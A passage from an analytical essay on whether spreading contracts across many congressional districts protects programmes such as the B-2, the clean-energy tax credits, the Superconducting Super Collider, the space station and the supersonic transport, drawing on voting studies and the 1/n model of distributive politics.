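- how many years of past orders to include
- whether to use a firm's head office or the place where the work happens.

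Generous counting can greatly raise the number of districts without adding any jobs. The map in Aircraft Carrier Industrial Base Coalition's *Economic Impact of the U.S Navy's Aircraft Carrier Industrial Base* (2020), published by the carriers' own suppliers, shows more than 2,000 companies in 46 states and 288 districts, and its lowest spending band starts at $0. Opalo's post includes a map of the F-35's parts that covers only "more than 90" districts, although the F-35 is a much larger programme than the B-2 was. The two counts probably differ mainly in method.

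Job totals can be inflated in a similar way. *Jobs, Jobs, Jobs*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports a Lockheed manager's claim that continuing the F-22 would preserve 90,000 to 95,000 jobs "both directly and indirectly". Indirect jobs include those at suppliers and, in many such estimates, those that depend on workers' spending. Their number is estimated with a model, and few of the people who hold them know that their jobs depend at all on the F-22.

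### Why a district asks for too much

Front-loading and lobbying both involve some deception, but a programme can grow too large even when everyone knows its price. Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen explained why in 1981. Let b(x) be the value to a district of a local project of size x, and c(x) its cost. At the efficient size, another unit is worth what it costs, so b′(x) = c′(x). But if n districts share the bill equally, the district pays only c(x)/n, and it wants to keep building until b′(x) = c′(x)/n. If each extra unit is worth less than the last, the district wants a project larger than the efficient size, and the more districts share the bill, the larger the project it wants.

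Suppose a district wants a flood wall that costs $4 million a mile, and the value of an extra mile falls steadily from $10 million at the start to nothing at the tenth mile. If the district pays the full cost, it should stop at six miles, where an extra mile is worth $4 million. If it splits the cost with one other district, an extra mile costs it $2 million, and it prefers eight miles. If four districts split the cost, it prefers nine miles, and if 435 do, it prefers very nearly ten. The last four miles together cost $16 million and are worth $8 million.

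If every district gets the wall it wants, each pays a small share of every wall, and those shares add up to the full price of one. Each district then gets a wall worth about $50 million for $40 million, a gain of $10 million. If they had all stopped at six miles, each would have gained $18 million. No district can fix this alone, because a district that shortens its own wall loses the protection of the miles it gives up and keeps less than a quarter of one per cent of the saving.

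A bomber fits the model less neatly than a flood wall, because the whole country shares its military value. Weingast and his colleagues covered this case by also assuming that a legislator counts money spent in the district as a benefit, where an economist would count it as a cost. A member whose constituents make wing panels may then prefer the more expensive of two designs if it needs more panels. The n in the formula is the number of districts that pay, so spreading contracts more widely doesn't change it. Primo and Snyder (2008), in *Distributive Politics and the Law of 1/n*, showed that having more districts can mean less spending, rather than more, under some conditions, for instance when a project also benefits neighbours whose interests its sponsor ignores.

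### Many mild supporters or a few fierce ones

The 1/n model explains why a district would ask for too much, but not how widely a contractor should spread the work. A hypothetical programme costs $10 billion a year, and taxpayers in 435 districts share the bill equally, at about $23 million per district.

| Districts with contracts | Contracts in each | Gain after its share of the tax | Paid by all the districts without contracts |
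|---|---|---|---|
| 383 | $26 million | $3 million | $1.2 billion |
| 218 | $46 million | $23 million | $5.0 billion |
| 40 | $250 million | $227 million | $9.1 billion |

With spending in 383 districts, the programme has a large nominal majority, but each district gains only $3 million, so its member could be won over with money for a rival project. With 40 districts, every member has a strong reason to fight for the programme, but they are 178 votes short of a House majority and have to bargain for the rest. An even split over 218 districts gives a bare majority of members with a moderate stake, and the programme fails if one of them is absent.

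Fallows described the usual reasoning in the trade, which is that two $5 million contracts in two districts are twice as good as one of $10 million, and three of $3 million are better still. This assumes that a small contract is enough to win a member of Congress's full support. The reasoning fails if support grows with the size of the contract, because three members who mildly favour a programme may all give way when the leadership wants their votes for something else.

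The table also assumes that members subtract the tax. Many won't, because their voters hardly notice it, and those members will count the full $26 million as a gain. Spreading the spending widely therefore works best on members whose voters never weigh the tax against the money they receive.

In practice contractors don't split work evenly. Suppose 20 districts share $7 billion of the illustrative programme and another 363 share the remaining $3 billion. The first 20 get $350 million each. The other 363 get about $8 million each but pay $23 million each in tax, so they lose money. A supplier map would still show all 383 districts.

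The B-2 was closer to this lopsided pattern than to the even one. More than 34,000 people worked on it in 1989, and 14,000 of them worked for Northrop, mostly at Pico Rivera, near Los Angeles. If the other 20,000 had been spread evenly over 383 districts, each district would have had about 52. A typical district must have had fewer, because Boeing in Seattle and LTV in Texas made large sections of the aircraft.

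### Dependence

Fifty jobs matter more in a place with few other employers. Rebecca Thorpe, a political scientist, argues in *The American Warfare State* (2014) that a district's dependence on defence work explains its politics better than the number of dollars it receives. She traces the pattern to the Second World War, when the government placed military production in rural and semi-rural areas with little other industry. Many of those areas came to rely on the work, so their representatives had reason to protect it after the war, regardless of the threat from abroad.

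A hypothetical parts factory with 300 employees provides 7.5% of the jobs in a county with 4,000 jobs, but only 0.015% in a metropolitan area with two million. If it closes, machinists in the city can look for work across town, while those in the county may have to move, which would hurt local shops, the school budget and house prices. By this reasoning, a member of Congress from the county would be expected to defend a $30 million contract harder than a member from the city defends a $200 million one. Researchers can test this prediction against votes in Congress.

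Dependence can also change with the economy. The Los Angeles Times' *Berman Feels the Heat Over Defense Cuts* (1991) describes how Howard Berman, a Democrat from the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles, had often voted against weapons that employed his constituents. When he voted in 1991 for deep cuts to the B-2, which Northrop assembled on the edge of his district, he met more anger at home than before because aerospace firms were laying people off across the region. Los Angeles is unlike the isolated county in Thorpe's argument, but the slump in aerospace had left the industry's workers with similarly few alternatives. Budget cuts often hit several programmes at once, so legislators may find a supplier hardest to give up when they most need to save money.

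### Where the subcontract money goes

When Northrop released its count, outsiders had no good way to check it, but since March 2011 prime contractors have had to report their subcontracts on federal contracts of $25,000 or more. Park and her colleagues used these records to follow American defence money from prime contractors to subcontractors, and matched the firms to data on their employment and sales.

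They found that about 70% of subcontracts go to a firm in another state and 90% to one in another county. The spread is wider by value, with only 22% of the dollars staying in the prime contractor's state. The supplier maps are therefore broadly right that the money spreads widely, and a list of prime contracts misses many of the places with a stake in a programme.

The effect on jobs is much weaker. Park and colleagues compared the effects of defence prime contracts and subcontracts on US counties. When a county received prime contracts worth 1% of its earnings, its earnings rose by about 0.13% over two years and 0.26% over four. The same sum in subcontracts raised earnings by 0.03% over two years, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and 0.12% over four. Employment followed a similar pattern. Among individual establishments, an extra $1 million in prime contracts was associated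 with 0.2% more employment, and an extra $1 million in subcontracts with no increase.

Part of the explanation is that most subcontract dollars go to establishments with at least 50 employees and to makers of goods, and large establishments tend to add few workers when an order comes in. Small firms hired about as readily for a subcontract as for a prime contract, but they receive less of the money. Subcontracts are also less likely than prime contracts to be followed by another the next year, and a manager who doubts that an order will recur has little reason to hire. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and its firm-level results leave out establishments with more than 1,000 employees, which include the big assembly plants. This omission probably matters more for prime contractors than for their suppliers.

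The paper estimates the cost of one job for one year at about $330,000 in 2019 dollars, averaged over both kinds of contract. At that price, the $26 million that each of 383 districts received in the illustration would support about 80 jobs, and probably fewer if it came as subcontracts. That is too few to form much of a voting bloc in a district of roughly 760,000 people. Large sums also tend to go to coastal areas and big population centres, where, by Thorpe's argument, a given contract matters least.

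A member of Congress with a few dozen supplier jobs in their district has a reason not to lead opposition to a programme, but little reason to call in favours to save it. Members who will do that are more likely to represent the district with the prime contractor's plant, or a small town where one supplier is the main employer. If so, a contractor gains much less from placing work in a two-hundredth district than from keeping the assembly line in the district of a senior member of the appropriations committee.

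The evidence on jobs could still understate the political value of subcontracts. Park and her colleagues measured the effect of new work, and a closure may hurt more than a new order helps, particularly if the supplier has bought machines it can't use for anything else. Owners care about sales as well as payrolls, and can lobby without the support of many workers. Legislators may also simply believe the contractor's job figures. And a contractor can reach members of Congress who have little of its work in their states or districts. Before Northrop Grumman won the B-21 contract in 2015, it had given money to the campaigns of 224 members, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *New strategic bomber contract awarded after millions of dollars worth of lobbying*.

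## Whether contracts change legislators' votes

In UW Today's *Rebecca Thorpe studies military spending in new book The American Warfare State* (2014), Thorpe contrasts hundreds of case studies, in which politicians fight for weapons built in their states and districts, with statistical research that mostly finds contracts have no systematic effect on members' support for military spending. Part of this difference probably comes from how researchers choose their cases. A member who fights for a local factory makes a good story, but few people write about members who vote against one in their own district.

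### Ideology against contracts

The statistical studies use recorded votes to test whether members with local contracts supported a weapon more often than members with similar general views but no contracts. Richard Fleisher's 1985 study of Senate votes on the B-1 bomber found that a senator's ideology predicted the vote far better than the B-1 money going to the senator's state. James Lindsay reached much the same conclusion in 1990 from votes on strategic weapons, meaning nuclear missiles, bombers and the defences against them. His book *Congress and Nuclear Weapons* combined committee and floor behaviour with histories of the Trident submarine and the M-X, Pershing II and anti-satellite missiles. Kenneth Mayer's 1991 book on defence contracting also played down the effect of contracts on votes, though members worked hard to bring contracts home and took credit for them.

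Lindsay argued that local interests show most clearly in legislation on military bases, according to Reilly (2024) in *The Political Economy of Rising Defense Costs*. Congress gave itself so much power to obstruct closures that the Pentagon began none between early 1979 and 1985. A base is in one place and people nearby know who works there, whereas a bomber's parts come from hundreds of places. Opponents of a bomber can also object to it on strategic grounds. If visibility explains the difference between bases and bombers, a final assembly plant should influence votes more than a subcontractor does.

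One weakness of the results on weapons is that researchers usually measure ideology from votes. *The Phantom Menace* (Jarvis, 2001), a study of missile defence in Congress, uses two standard scores, one that a liberal lobby group calculates from 20 votes a year and one that political scientists calculate from nearly all recorded votes. If a moderate member votes for several bombers only because constituents build them, those votes can make the member's score more conservative, and researchers then attribute the votes to ideology. Few defence votes enter either score, so the error may be small, but it always favours ideology over contracts as the explanation.

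*Economic Interests and Congressional Voting on Security Issues*, which examines key Senate votes from 1947 to 2000, makes two other objections. Earlier researchers counted only the benefits of supplying military goods and ignored a state's economic stake in the aims of security policy. A port that depends on foreign trade might favour a large navy even if it builds no ships. The effect of ideology on these votes changed greatly over the period, so a result from the B-1 debates may not apply to other decades.

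### Thorpe's test of dependence

Thorpe thought earlier researchers had missed an effect because they looked for it among all members at once. She mapped the plants of major defence companies and asked whether members from districts that rely heavily on them vote differently. *Appendix 5.2. House Roll-Call Votes* lists the 34 votes she used from 1993 to 1998, on subjects such as the B-2, the F-22, missile defence and overall cuts. Each member's score ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the member always took the side that favours military spending or arms sales.

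Party made a large difference. Thorpe's *Appendix 5.1. Descriptive statistics* gives an average score of 0.88 for Republicans and 0.41 for Democrats, over 1,305 observations (435 districts in each of three Congresses). Based on these averages and the spread around them, party alone accounts for a little under half of the variation. Other factors, including local plants, could explain the rest. Democrats in particular disagreed widely among themselves.

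Thorpe measured a district's reliance by combining its number of defence plants with how thinly populated it was. She found that the most consistent supporters of military spending and war came disproportionately from heavily reliant districts. Her *Appendix 6.2. Economically reliant districts* lists Alaska, with 13 defence facilities and about two people per square mile, and a Mississippi district, also with 13, whose member was the Democrat Gene Taylor. Population density is a rough substitute for whether people could find other work, which is what Thorpe wanted to know. Alaska, for example, has few people but has an oil industry.

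This result fits the earlier ones better than it first appears to. Contracts could strongly affect perhaps 50 members and hardly affect the other 385, and an average over the whole House would then show very little effect. Whether 50 members can change the outcome depends on how close the vote is. The House rejected an amendment to remove money for more B-2 bombers by 219 to 203 in 1995, and a similar one by 216 to 209 in 1997. Four members changing sides would have reversed the second result. By contrast, a 1995 attempt to cut $1 billion from F-22 development lost by 293 to 126, and 84 members would have had to change sides to reverse it.

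A later study of votes on military spending also found that party correlated most closely with how legislators voted, according to a digest by the War Prevention Initiative. Democrats cast 104 of the 120 votes against a defence policy bill in the Congress of 2011–12. Legislators from districts with more veterans or lower unemployment were more likely to support military spending. The unemployment result is awkward for the dependence argument, which implies that support should be strongest where other jobs are scarcest. But defence work may itself have kept unemployment down in the districts where it was low.

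### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Contracts often go to places whose representatives already favour military spending. Suppose that 100 districts have a bomber contract and 300 have none. Hawks represent 80 of the districts with a contract and 120 of those without. Hawks vote for the bomber 90% of the time and doves 20% of the time, whether or not their district has a contract. The bomber then gets 76% of the votes from districts with contracts and 48% from the rest, a gap of 28 percentage points, even though no contract has changed a vote.

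Committee seats raise the same problem. In *The Reciprocal Relationship between State Defense Interest and Committee Representation in Congress*, Carsey and Rundquist (1999) asked whether a state's seats on defence committees bring it contracts or its contracts lead to the seats. According to Reilly's summary, they found that both happen in the House, with local interests putting members on the committees and those members' constituents then receiving the benefits. A study that compares committee members with other legislators at a single point in time can't separate the two effects.

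Controlling for party and ideology deals with some of this, but it may also remove part of the effect of contracts. *How the American military economy promotes bipartisan support for large defense budgets* (Thorpe 2016) reports that government investment in the military since the Second World War stimulated the economies of regions that now mostly vote Republican. If defence work helped to make some of those regions more conservative, part of its effect on Congress now comes through the kind of person voters elect. Comparing two equally conservative members would miss that part. Nobody can measure it cleanly, because the same regions changed for many other reasons, including civil rights, migration and religion.

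Missing data on subcontracts also hide some of the effect. Thorpe's *Appendix 6.1. Descriptive statistics* has subcontract counts for only 870 district observations, half as many as for prime contracts. The median district had no prime contracts and one subcontract. A researcher who counted only prime contracts would therefore treat some districts with defence work as having none, which would normally make contracts look less influential than they are. The error may be small, since subcontracts seem to add few jobs.

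Influence can also work where no one records a vote. Jarvis points out that many bills die in committee, so the bills that reach a floor vote are an unusual sample. He expected floor votes to follow party and ideology, because an opponent can use them in a campaign, and expected campaign contributions and district interests to matter more in less public activity. He therefore also looked at cosponsorship, in which members formally add their names to a bill. But cosponsorship is still public, and a member can use it to please a contractor without securing any money. Jarvis, who had worked in the House, also describes the "wish lists" that members submit during the defence budget process, sorted into district, state and national interests.

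*Politics and Defense Capabilities* (Davis, 2014) describes spending that a study of floor votes would miss. In four successive years, Silvestre Reyes, a Texas Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, added no-bid contracts to the defence budget for Digital Fusion, a small company with a branch in his district. The contracts totalled $7.95 million, and the Pentagon had requested none of them. One, for $2.6 million, was part of a $461 billion defence bill, and almost no one would decide how to vote on such a bill because of that item. The case is good evidence that a committee member can direct small sums, but saving a bomber that the president wants to end is much harder.

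### What voters reward

If contracts affect votes because members fear the voters, then members who win federal money for their districts should do better at elections. Kriner and Reeves (2012) review the evidence on Congress in *The Influence of Federal Spending on Presidential Elections* and describe mostly null results. In a 1996 study they cite, Bickers and Stein estimated that a very large increase in federal awards to a district reduced the chance of a strong challenger by only two percentage points in the primary and slightly less than four in the general election.

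These studies may underestimate the electoral reward of spending, because the members most at risk of losing have the most reason to seek money for their districts. Their weakness with voters may then hide the benefit. Levitt and Snyder tried to remove this bias in 1997 by using variation in spending that did not depend on how vulnerable the incumbent was. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in spending, which is fairly large for their data, brought the incumbent an extra 5% of the vote. That would decide a close race, although few House members face one.

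Kriner and Reeves studied presidential elections between 1988 and 2008. Presidents or their party's nominees did better in counties where federal grants had risen. The effect was stronger in battleground states and in counties whose members of Congress belonged to the president's party, and weaker among conservative voters. Voters may find it easier to credit a president than one of 435 representatives. If the same pattern holds when spending falls, cuts lose a president more votes in counties represented by the president's party than in those represented by the opposition.

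Members of Congress may still fear losing jobs, despite the weak results. The studies mostly compare places that received more money with places that received less, and a grant for a water project is less memorable than a factory closure. The fear is also hard to test, because if nearly all members with a large plant defend it, researchers will find hardly any who let one close and then faced the voters. A colleague who heard about the anger Howard Berman met over the B-2 might have drawn a lesson from it even if Berman's seat was never at risk.

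### The clean-energy tax credits

In a better test, the money would arrive after members had taken a position. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, President Biden's climate law, comes close. No Republican in either chamber voted for it. The law gave tax credits to companies that built wind and solar farms or made batteries and other equipment, and to people who bought electric cars.

Companies then announced most of their investment in Republican House districts. These districts had nearly 60% of the large projects announced in the act's first two years and 85% of the investment, according to E2, a business group that favours the credits. Cheap land and states eager for factories probably explain most of this, but the distribution was also close to ideal for helping the programme survive a Republican government.

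Some Republicans did change what they said. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked the Speaker not to repeal the credits wholesale, and in March 2025, 21 sent a similar letter to the chairman of the tax-writing committee. Four Republican senators wrote to their leader in April. The 21 were about a tenth of the party's House members, so most Republicans with projects in their districts did not sign.

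Nearly all the signatories still voted for deep cuts to the credits, which the party included in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, its main tax and spending law of 2025. The House passed its version in May by 215 to 214. The Senate passed a revised bill on 1 July by 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie, and the House approved it two days later by 218 to 214. Only two House Republicans opposed the final bill. One of them, Thomas Massie of Kentucky, had not signed the letter, so at least 20 of the 21 signatories voted in favour. If two of them had switched sides, the bill would have failed on a tied vote. Three of the four senators also voted for it. The fourth, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed it mainly because of its cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

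These members knew how to use a narrow majority to win concessions. Andrew Garbarino of New York, who organised the House letters, also belonged to a small group of Republicans who threatened to defeat the bill unless it let people deduct more of their state and local taxes on their federal returns. The group got the limit raised from $10,000 to $40,000. The signatories never made the same threat over the credits. Many voters in Garbarino's suburban district pay high property taxes and would notice the larger deduction, while the credits went mostly to companies.

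The supporters of the credits did obtain better terms. The House version would have ended the credits for new wind and solar farms unless construction began within 60 days of the law's enactment. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and the two Republican senators from Iowa, which gets more than half its electricity from wind, pressed for more time. The final law gave developers a year to start. The Senate also dropped a proposed new tax on wind and solar projects. Different credits ended up with very different treatment:

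| Credit for | Treatment in the 2025 law |
|---|---|
| Buying an electric car | Ended after September 2025 |
| Home solar panels | Ended after December 2025 |
| New wind and solar farms | Construction must start by 4 July 2026, or the site must operate by the end of 2027 |
| Making batteries and solar parts | Available until 2032, with new limits on Chinese involvement |
| Making wind-turbine parts | Ends after 2027 |
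| New nuclear, geothermal and battery storage | Full credit if construction starts by the end of 2033 |
| Clean transport fuels, including ethanol | Extended by two years, to 2029 |

The table gives the supplier theory some support. Battery factories kept their credit, while car buyers, who are scattered across every district, lost theirs within three months. Farm-state Republicans had already protected biofuels in 2023, when their votes were needed for a bill that would have repealed most of the other credits. But party preferences also explain much of the pattern. Many Republicans liked nuclear and geothermal power before any of this investment arrived, and President Trump had campaigned against wind turbines. Wind-turbine factories lost their credit five years before battery factories did, though their workers presumably matter just as much to a member of Congress.

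The vote was also a poor measure of what members thought about the credits, because they never voted on the credits separately. A Republican who voted no would have helped to defeat the party's tax cuts, and with them much of the president's programme. Buddy Carter, whose Georgia district contains Hyundai's new electric-vehicle plant, signed the 2024 letter and voted for the bill. He might have voted to keep the credits if the House had considered them alone. This limits what the test can show, but Congress decides many such questions this way. Party leaders can put a cut into a bill that their members are unwilling to defeat, and a programme's supporters can put it into a spending bill that no president wants to veto.

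Much of the investment had also been announced but not yet built in 2025, so it had few permanent workers to defend it. The credits show that announced projects did not protect a programme, even though they were widely spread and in politically important places. They are weaker evidence about factories that have employed people for 20 years.

### Party and the contracts cancelled in 2025

The Trump administration also ended many contracts in 2025 without asking Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Canceled Federal Contract Work Falls Mostly on Blue Districts* (2025) reports an October analysis of Bloomberg Government's contracting data. The cancelled task orders (orders for particular jobs under a larger contract) had a lifetime value of $21.1 billion. Of this, $17.5 billion was for work in Democratic districts and $3.6 billion for work in Republican districts, although the two parties had almost equal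 numbers of affected districts.

A contractor who had counted only districts would have expected cancellations to hit both parties' districts equally. The figures are consistent with the idea that a programme's partisan alignment protects it better than a long list of districts does, but they don't establish it, because they leave out how much work could have been cancelled in each party's districts.

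If Democratic districts had half of the work in the agencies that the administration cut, their contracts would have been nearly five times as likely to be cancelled, dollar for dollar, as those in Republican districts. If they had 80% of the work, their contracts would have been only about 20% more likely to be cancelled. The second case is plausible because federal contractors cluster in the suburbs of Washington, which mostly elect Democrats, and because the analysis counts domestic management and administration as work done in the district. The administration may have chosen agencies it disliked, such as the foreign aid agency, and hit Democratic districts because those agencies' contractors were there.

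The Energy Department's grants provide a sharper comparison. In October 2025, at the start of a government shutdown, the administration cancelled about $7.6 billion of awards for energy projects. The White House budget director listed 16 states where the projects were, all of which had voted for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, in 2024. Similar projects in states that had voted for Trump kept their money, so the kind of programme can't explain the difference, and the party each state had voted for clearly mattered. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled, in a case brought by some of the recipients, that choosing grants this way violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Kriner and Reeves's findings would also lead us to expect this pattern from a president who wants to avoid losses among his own supporters.

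The clean-energy credits complicate that conclusion, because Republicans cut them even though Republican districts had most of the investment. In both cases, Democrats had created the programme and the party in power disliked it. That dislike seems to be why the programmes were cut, and the party of a district could then affect who lost most, at least where officials could choose among individual grants. A tax credit leaves less room for that choice, because a solar developer in Texas claims it under the same rules as one in California. Officials also cancelled the grants and contracts without needing votes in Congress, so having suppliers in many districts gave those programmes little protection.

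## Programmes Congress cancelled and programmes it kept

On 23 June 1993 the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 to keep building a space station. The next day it voted 280 to 150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider. Almost the same members voted both times, under the same pressure to reduce the budget deficit, and both projects brought a lot of work to Texas. Few other cases allow such a close comparison between a programme Congress kept and one it cancelled.

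Both projects had a longer history in the House:

| Project | House vote | To keep | To end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider | 1989 | 331 | 92 |
| Collider | 1991 | 251 | 165 |
| Collider | June 1992 | 181 | 232 |
| Collider | 24 June 1993 | 150 | 280 |
| Collider | 19 October 1993 | 143 | 282 |
| Station | April 1992 | 254 | 159 |
| Station | July 1992 | 237 | 181 |
| Station | 23 June 1993 | 216 | 215 |
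| Station | 28 June 1993 | 220 | 196 |
| Station | June 1994 | 278 | 155 |

### How the collider lost the House

When President Reagan approved the collider in 1987, the Energy Department expected it to cost about $4.4 billion, according to *October 1993*, a short history from the American Physical Society. The estimate rose to $5.9 billion in 1989, $8.25 billion in 1990 and about $11 billion in 1993. The House voted overwhelmingly in 1989 to start construction, according to Riordan's *A bridge too far* (2016), but turned against the project in June 1992. Only the Senate's support kept it funded for another year.

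The same thing nearly happened in 1993. On 30 September the Senate voted by 57 to 42 to keep the collider (Voteview, *103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 296*, 1993). Negotiators from the two chambers then put its full funding into the final bill. On 19 October the House voted by 282 to 143 to send its negotiators back with instructions to end the project. (APS gives 283 to 143 and a date eight days later, but AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993) lists the collider's 143 supporters by name under the earlier date.) Two days after the vote, the negotiators agreed to spend the year's $640 million on closing the project down. By then the collider had cost about $2 billion. GAO's *Federal Research* (1994) puts the federal share at about $1.6 billion and Texas's at $279 million, plus land.

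Opponents had gained only two votes since June. The important difference from 1992 was that the House refused to give way. *Looking Back* (1993), a newsletter item from the American Institute of Physics, suggests that the collider's supporters strengthened the House's resistance by keeping critics out of the negotiations and then funding the project in full. Members with no strong view on particle physics could still resent a handful of colleagues overruling them.

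### The collider's contracts

According to Kevles's *Good-bye to the SSC*, the collider's defenders told the House in 1993 that the project had awarded some 20,000 contracts to businesses in most states. Most of these must have been small or already complete, because GAO counted only 1,278 subcontracts that the Energy Department considered terminating. Still, the project had spread its money much more widely by 1993 than in 1989. Over the same four years, its support in the House fell from 78% of votes to 34%.

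The contracts had a clear effect only where they were large. Comparing AIP's list with the state delegations shows that 27 of the 30 Texans voted for the collider in October, as did six of the seven members from Louisiana, where General Dynamics planned a large magnet factory. Members from the other 48 states voted against it, 279 to 110. The Louisiana factory also helped in the Senate. J. Bennett Johnston, who chaired the subcommittee that controlled the collider's budget, had opposed it until General Dynamics committed to the site, and then became its leading defender. Kevles adds that Johnston developed a real enthusiasm for the physics, so the factory may not have been his only reason.

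California is a better test of whether scattered contracts win votes. By February 1993 the collider project had awarded 1,461 contracts there, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993), but on 24 June only 18 of the state's 52 House members voted to keep it. The day before, 33 of them had voted to keep the space station. Two of the station's three prime contractors were Californian companies, with more than $6 billion of work between them. The station received 66 more votes than the collider, and California accounted for 15 of those, nearly a quarter, with about an eighth of the House's members.

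The choice of Texas had also weakened support for the collider. More than half the states had taken steps to bid for it, and each could hope for thousands of jobs until Texas won in November 1988. Basuchoudhary, Pecorino and Shughart (1999), in *Reversal of Fortune*, found that members from the other states in contention were significantly more likely than other members to switch from supporting the collider to opposing it. Losing the bid can't explain the whole decline, since the 331 to 92 vote in favour came after the site was known. But it may have left those members with little reason to keep supporting the collider when its cost rose.

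### Why the station did better

Cost growth doesn't explain why the House preferred the station. When Reagan announced it in 1984, NASA expected to develop it for $8 billion, but later estimates passed $35 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993). The later estimates cover more of the work, but the increase was still probably worse than the collider's. NASA had also spent $9 billion without beginning construction, over four times what the collider's builders had spent.

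President Clinton responded to the budget squeeze by ordering NASA to design a smaller space station. The House voted on a version that would cost $25.5 billion, which members could support while claiming to have saved money. For the collider, Clinton instead proposed spreading the work over three more years, which lowered the annual cost but raised the total to almost $11 billion. The physicists had already turned down a smaller machine. In 1989 Wolfgang Panofsky, a leading accelerator physicist, suggested cutting the collider's energy by an eighth to save hundreds of millions of dollars, but most of his colleagues feared it might then miss the particles they were looking for. Riordan thinks a collider half the size, or an extension of an existing laboratory, would probably have survived. Nobody can test that, but the station's history makes it plausible.

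Handberg (2001), in *Congress, Constituency, And Jobs*, attributes the difference mainly to constituencies. NASA built national support by distributing contracts, while members saw the collider as a Texan project that did little for anyone else. A collider spokesman similarly told AIP that the project was large enough to attract attention but too small to have enough jobs behind it. The station was to receive $2.1 billion a year, more than three times the collider's budget, so it could support large contracts in several states. Members from Alabama, Florida and Texas, where much of the work was, backed it almost unanimously.

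Even so, 18 Californians voted to end the station. One of them, Anthony Beilenson, represented many of its workers and had just heard a personal appeal from Vice-President Al Gore. He said he didn't consider the station a wise use of taxes. Supplier jobs made a member's support more likely but did not guarantee it.

Foreign partners also helped the station survive. Canada, Japan and European countries had spent heavily on laboratories that would form part of it, and cancelling it would have broken promises to allied governments. The collider's backers had assured Congress that a third of its cost would come from outside the federal government. Texas promised $1 billion, which left $1.7 billion for other countries to provide, but by 1992 the only foreign pledge was $50 million of equipment and services from India. Riordan believes the Reagan administration had made partnership difficult from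 the start by promoting the collider as a way to restore American leadership in physics.

The White House also worked harder for the station than for the collider, though Clinton supported both. Daniel Goldin, the head of NASA, made more than 100 calls to undecided members in the 36 hours before the first station vote. Before the second, the White House summoned over two dozen newly elected Democrats to see Gore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Again OKs Smaller Space Station* (1993). In 1992 the House had voted against the collider by 51 votes even though President George H. W. Bush, a Texan, had campaigned hard for it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wanted to end the collider, described his administration as "lobbying furiously". More effort from Clinton might have reduced the margin in 1993, but saving the collider would have meant changing about 70 members'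 minds.

Budget pressure affected both the collider and the station, so it can explain why both lost support but not why Congress cancelled only the collider. Congress had capped domestic spending in 1990, so money for one project came at the expense of others. Voters had also just elected more than 110 new members, many of whom had promised cuts. Of the 113 new members who voted on the collider, 81 opposed it. A majority of the new members also opposed the station.

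In early 1993 the collider's managers still lacked a working system to track costs and schedules, which made it easy for opponents to call the project wasteful. Physicists in other fields also testified against it. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solids, told Congress that his own field gave society more for much less money. His testimony meant that members who understood little of the science could cite a distinguished scientist when they voted no.

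The station was also less close to cancellation than its one-vote victory suggests. The vote on 23 June concerned an authorisation bill, which sets policy and spending limits but doesn't provide money. On the spending bill five days later, the station won by 24. Its supporters gained only four votes, and its opponents lost 19, partly because many members were absent on a Monday, as AIP's *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993) notes. A year later the margin was 123. In the first vote, anything that moved a single member could have changed the result, including the California contracts, Goldin's calls or the promises to Japan, so the one-vote margin can't show which mattered most. The 66-vote gap between the projects is more informative, and large, concentrated contracts explain a fair part of it.

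### The supersonic transport

Congress had ended large civilian programmes before, against the wishes of presidents and influential senators. In 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to helping industry build a supersonic airliner to compete with the Anglo-French Concorde. Boeing, based in Washington state, won the design competition. The state's senators, Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, were powerful and chaired committees on which many of their colleagues depended. The Senate voted to keep funding the airliner by 58 to 31 in 1966, 54 to 19 in 1967 and 58 to 22 in 1969. After the 1967 vote Magnuson boasted to a reporter that he could have persuaded half of the 19 opponents to switch sides if he had needed them.

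Opponents already had strong evidence when Congress voted in 1969. Committees that President Nixon set up had found that the aircraft would be intolerably noisy and might never compete with ordinary jets. Henry Reuss, a Democratic congressman, obtained some of the committees' papers before the votes, but they made almost no difference. *The Supersonic Transport*, a study of scientists' part in the dispute, attributes this to the network of favours that members used to protect companies in their states.

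Support then collapsed within a year. In May 1970 the House kept the programme on a procedural vote. *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974) gives the count as 176 to 162, while *The Supersonic Transport* gives it as 176 to 172. In December the Senate voted by 52 to 41 to remove all the money. A compromise kept the work going for three months, but in March 1971 the House voted by 217 to 203 to end it, and the Senate agreed. Supporters made a last attempt in May, when the House voted to spend the closing-down money on further development, but the Senate refused by 58 to 37. The government had spent nearly $1 billion, though Kennedy had proposed limiting its contribution to $750 million.

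Opponents had turned the aircraft into a national issue in an election year, though Boeing's suppliers were no weaker than before. William Shurcliff, a Massachusetts physicist, had founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it from home in his spare time. Environmental groups joined the opposition, and some scientists warned that exhaust from the aircraft could damage the ozone layer. Nixon also asked for $290 million in 1970, more than three times the previous year's appropriation, while the Vietnam War was straining the budget. An aide to Magnuson explained afterwards that trading votes and pressuring colleagues works when an issue is obscure, but not when the whole country is watching.

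Both sides also argued over the value of the contracts. The Transportation Department sent every member's office a map of the subcontracts each state could expect. George Eads, an economist at Princeton, drew a rival map that subtracted each state's share of the tax, a calculation voters seldom make for themselves. His map showed that all but a few states would pay more than they received.

Supporters' job claims were also weak. Unions and aerospace companies promised 150,000 jobs in advertisements, and other estimates reached 400,000. Wassily Leontief, a Harvard economist, expected fewer than 3,000 new jobs in the near future, because the programme was building only two prototypes. In December 1970 a Boeing spokesman counted 4,800 jobs connected with the aircraft in Seattle. Boeing had cut its workforce there from 101,000 to 55,000 in two years, mainly because airlines were buying fewer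 of its other aircraft. The programme did not yet supply much of the work the city badly needed, so the case is a weaker test of supplier power than the sums involved suggest.

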